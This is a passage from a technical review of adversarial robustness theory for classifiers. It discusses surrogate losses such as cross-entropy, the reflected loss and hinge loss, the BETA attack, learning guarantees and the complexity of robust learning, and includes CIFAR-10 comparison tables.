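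| | Original input | Cross-entropy maximiser | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, −1) | (0, −0.2) | (0.57, −0.43) |
| Scores | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Predicted class | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Cross-entropy depends on the scores of both wrong classes. Moving the input straight up raises the loss most because it brings both scores close to class 1's, but neither exceeds it. Moving the input diagonally lets class 3's score exceed class 1's, while class 2's falls behind.

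The difference can be larger with more classes. If a ten-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, another class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, its prediction is correct and its cross-entropy is 2.21. If it gives the correct class 0.49 and another class 0.51, its prediction is wrong but its cross-entropy is only 0.71.

Minimising the exact supremum of the cross-entropy lowers an upper bound on the adversarial risk. Every misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so the supremum divided by ln 2 is never below the adversarial zero-one loss, even when the maximiser itself is classified correctly. In the example, this ratio is 1.40. Robey and colleagues therefore overstate the problem for training when they conclude that replacing the classification error with a surrogate removes all guarantees on the robustness of the trained classifier.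 They are right about evaluation, since counting errors at the cross-entropy maximisers can underestimate the adversarial risk.

One remedy is an attack called BETA ("best targeted attack"). For each wrong class, it maximises the lead of that class's score over the correct class's score, then keeps the perturbation with the largest lead. If the search is exact, it finds a perturbation that causes an error whenever one exists. Training then minimises the cross-entropy at the perturbation BETA finds, so the attacker and learner no longer optimise the same function.

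They compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and for the last checkpoint.

| Training method | PGD, best | PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.85 | 42.31 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
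| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA gives no gain over PGD. But its accuracy hardly falls later in training, whereas the PGD-trained network loses almost 7 points under the PGD attack. Robey and colleagues take this as a sign that such "robust overfitting" comes from using the wrong surrogate in the attack.

The evidence for that explanation is limited. Under APGD, the PGD network loses only 1.7 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. BETA also runs a separate attack for each of the nine wrong classes, so ten steps of BETA require about nine times as many gradient computations as ten steps of PGD. A comparison using the same number of gradient computations would show how much of the benefit comes from the objective.

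When used to evaluate nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, BETA gave accuracy estimates within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times as fast on average. But a targeted version of APGD, which is already part of AutoAttack, was at least as strong on all nine with the same number of steps. BETA's benefit therefore seems to come from targeting each class separately, which existing attacks already did.

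### Reflecting the loss

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, also change the attacker's objective, but for binary classification. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker maximises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−t)), which is an upper bound on the zero-one loss up to a constant factor. In their method, the attacker instead maximises the reflected loss, −ln(1 + e^t), which is a lower bound on the zero-one loss.

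The logistic loss and its reflection both decrease as the margin grows, so maximising either one exactly gives the same perturbation. The reflection only changes the size of the gradient steps. At a margin of 5, the slope is about −0.007 for the logistic loss and −0.993 for the reflected loss, so an attack using the reflected loss moves fastest where the classifier is confidently right. The gradient with respect to the input points the same way for both losses, so an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, as is common under an ℓ∞ limit, takes identical steps. Mianjy and Arora report that the reflection made no significant difference to the performance of trained models.

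The benefit of the reflected loss is theoretical. It makes it possible to prove that PGD finds a good attack on a two-layer network with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a constant α instead of setting them to zero. The guarantee covers only attacks that push the margin below −β. With inputs of length 1, hidden weights scaled to total norm 1 and the paper's standard choice of output weights, no score exceeds 1 and β is at least 2γ(1 − α). For γ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, this bound is 0.18, so the guarantee does not cover errors with margins between −0.18 and 0. Shrinking the output weights reduces β, but it reduces every score in the same proportion. For linear functions, α is 1 and the restriction disappears.

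### Ranking classifiers by their surrogate risk

Le and colleagues asked which losses rank classifiers in the same order as the robust error rate does. Their adversary can shift the data distribution by a limited Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move. When the distance's exponent p is ∞, the limit applies to each input separately, as in ordinary adversarial training. When p is finite, the limit applies to an average over inputs, so the adversary can leave some inputs alone and move others further. With a budget of 8/255, the strongest attacks they tried reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 84.6% to 55.5% at p = ∞, 25.2% at p = 2 and 12.9% at p = 1.

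A loss provably ranks every pair of classifiers in the same order as the zero-one loss, for every dataset and radius, if and only if it is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. This rules out every loss with a useful gradient, but H-consistency is a much weaker requirement because it concerns only functions close to the lowest surrogate risk.

Even a loss with an H-consistency bound can therefore rank classifiers wrongly when their surrogate risks are well above the minimum, as the hinge loss did on robustly realizable data. It's safer to choose between trained models by their error rate under a strong attack.

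It is less clear how often this matters for real networks. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, Le and colleagues point to one network, out of eight comparison networks, whose order was reversed at all three values of p. Their most extreme reversals use single images chosen for that purpose.

### Learning from a finite sample

Applying an H-consistency bound to a finite sample also requires a uniform convergence bound, which limits the difference between training and population risk for all functions in H at once. The usual tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a family can match random signs assigned to the examples.

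For linear functions under attack, one can bound it directly. Let the inputs have length at most 1, let the adversary be Euclidean, and let ‖w‖ ≤ W and |b| ≤ B. The complexity of the worst margins is

E sup (1/n)·Σ σᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − γ‖w‖] ≤ [W(1 + γ/2) + B]/√n,

where the supremum is over w and b. The scores w·xᵢ contribute at most W/√n and the bias at most B/√n. The attack lowers every margin by the same γ‖w‖, so its contribution depends only on the sum of the signs and is at most γW/(2√n). With γ = 0.1, the attack adds only 5% to the contribution of the weights.

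An ℓ∞ adversary can add a much larger term. It lowers the margins by γ times the ℓ1 norm of w, and that norm can reach W√d in d dimensions when only the Euclidean norm is limited. The extra term becomes γW√d/(2√n), which is five times the ordinary W/√n for d = 10,000 and γ = 0.1. A sharper analysis could not remove the growth with √d, because weights of equal size can reach this order whenever the signs sum to a negative number. Limiting the ℓ1 norm of w removes it. Yin and colleagues found a similar effect for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained on a computable upper bound on the adversarial loss. Their sample bound does not depend explicitly on the dimension if the first-layer weights have a bounded ℓ1 norm.

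The slope of the ρ-margin loss is at most 1/ρ, so standard arguments give, with probability at least 95%,

ε_sample ≤ 2[W(1 + γ/2) + B]/(ρ√n) + 2.72/√n.

Suppose B ≥ ρ. Since ε_attack is zero for linear functions, the H-consistency bound becomes a learning guarantee:

R_γ(ĥ) − R_γ(H) ≤ ε_sample + ε_opt + [R_φ̃(H) − R_γ(H)].

More data reduce ε_sample but leave the last bracket unchanged. Raising W lowers the bracket and increases ε_sample.

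### When no classifier in the class is perfect

The bracket depends on the unknown distribution, but the comparison with a slightly stronger adversary, used earlier for linear functions of bounded norm, avoids it. With B = W and κ = ρ/W, that comparison gives

R_γ(ĥ) ≤ R_{γ+κ}(lin) + ε_sample + ε_opt,

where R_{γ+κ}(lin) is the lowest adversarial risk of any linear classifier at the larger radius. This excess-risk bound holds for misspecified models, meaning that the data need not come from a linear rule and every linear classifier may make errors. It also needs no noise condition.

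With B = W, the sample error is at most (4 + γ)/(κ√n) + 2.72/√n. The table gives its value for γ = 0.1.

| Extra radius κ | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.0044 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.0085 |
| 0.01 | above 1 | 0.41 | 0.041 |

Halving the extra radius takes about four times as much data for the same guarantee. These figures are worst-case limits, and a learner may do much better on a given distribution.

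### A class that no proper rule can learn

Linear functions have a finite sample bound because their worst margins are simple. In ordinary classification, a much weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. When it is finite, the function with the fewest training errors comes close to the best error rate in the class, with a sample size that does not depend on the distribution.

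Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 and proved that no proper learning rule, meaning one that always returns a member of the class, can robustly learn it. The result holds even if some function in the class has zero adversarial risk and the learner minimises the adversarial zero-one loss itself.

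The construction starts with 300 inputs whose perturbation balls do not overlap. Each function in the class has 100 weak inputs among these. It predicts −1 at one point in the ball around each weak input and +1 everywhere else. Every function therefore labels all 300 inputs +1 but can be attacked at its 100 weak inputs. No two functions predict −1 at the same point.

The VC dimension is at most 1 because of this last property. To label two points in every possible way, the class would need one function that predicts −1 at both points and another that predicts −1 only at the first. Both functions would then predict −1 at the first point, which the property rules out.

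Suppose we choose one function without telling the learner, and draw the data uniformly from the 200 inputs where that function is robust, all labelled +1. The learner sees 100 examples and must return a function with 100 weak inputs.

1. The labels carry no information, because every example has label +1 and every function predicts +1 there.
2. At least 200 of the 300 inputs remain unseen. The 100 weak inputs of the secret function are among them, and so are at least 100 inputs that can occur in the data. The learner has no way to tell the two groups apart.
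3. However it chooses, on average at least 50 of its function's weak inputs can occur in the data, which gives an adversarial risk of at least 50/200 = 1/4.

So for some choice of the secret function, the adversarial risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The same argument works for any sample size m, with 3m inputs. Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for all m into one class, still of VC dimension at most 1, so no sample size is enough for every distribution. But on any one of these distributions, a learner with enough data would see all the inputs and succeed.

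An "improper" rule may return functions from outside the class. In this example, it could return the constant +1, which has zero adversarial risk but is not in the class. Montasser and colleagues show that for every class of finite VC dimension and every adversary, some improper rule comes close to the best adversarial risk in the class, although it sometimes needs a sample whose size is exponential in the VC dimension.

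Changing the surrogate cannot help a proper learner here, because the obstacle remains even with the true loss. But the class is artificial, and linear functions with bounded weights do not have this problem. For neural networks, the theorem means that a finite VC dimension alone does not justify adversarial training.

### The cost of minimising a consistent loss

The remaining term, ε_opt, depends on whether an algorithm can find the minimum in reasonable time. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, studied this for linear classifiers, without assuming that a perfect one exists. They gave an efficient algorithm and a nearly matching hardness result, which leaves little room for a better algorithm. They also proved that the problem is harder for ℓ∞ perturbations than for ℓp perturbations with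 finite p ≥ 2.

A related problem is to find a linear classifier whose ordinary error rate is at most α times the lowest adversarial risk of any linear classifier, plus a small amount. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) gives nearly tight upper and lower bounds on how hard this problem is when α is a constant.

An efficient method for minimising the ρ-margin loss on every sample would solve that problem with α = 1, because the ordinary error rate of ĥ is at most R_γ(ĥ), which by the misspecified-model bound is at most R_{γ+κ}(lin) plus small terms. Any lower bound on the running time for that problem therefore also applies to minimising the ρ-margin loss. A smoother loss with an equally strong guarantee would be just as hard to minimise, so the flat parts of the ρ-margin loss are not the only obstacle.

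The same reasoning gives a computational argument against convex losses. A learner can efficiently minimise the supremum-based hinge loss over bounded linear functions, so if robust learning is hard, the hinge loss cannot have as strong a guarantee as the ρ-margin loss.

The hinge loss does have a weaker guarantee. Suppose γ = 0.1, W = B = 10 and ρ = 1, so κ = 0.1, and let ν be the lowest adversarial risk of any linear classifier at radius 0.2. No score under attack exceeds 21, so the best classifier's adversarial hinge risk is at most (1 + 21)ν. The table compares the guarantees for a million examples.

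| | ρ-margin loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on R_γ(ĥ), before sample and optimisation error | ν | 22ν |
| ε_sample | 0.044 | 0.10 |
| ε_opt after a million subgradient steps | no general limit | 0.021 |

If ν is 1%, the first row gives 1% for the ρ-margin loss and 22% for the hinge loss. Only the hinge guarantee applies to a classifier that a learner can be sure of computing. Either loss may do better in practice, because the hardness results and the factor of 22 are worst cases over distributions.

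Efficient training can succeed on easier data. Mianjy and Arora assume that some linear function without a bias separates the classes with a margin r greater than γ. For linear classifiers and inputs of length at most 1, adversarial training then produces a classifier with an expected adversarial risk of at most 2ε within

128(1 + γ)²/((r − γ)²ε²)

steps, each on a new example. With r = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is about 6.2 million examples for an adversarial risk of 10%. Their version for networks holds for any width, subject to the restriction on β, whereas Li and Telgarsky's guarantee needs very wide networks but covers data that no linear function separates. In Mianjy and Arora's setting, the best-in-class adversarial risk is zero, so the logistic loss they minimise already has a useful bound if the weights can grow.
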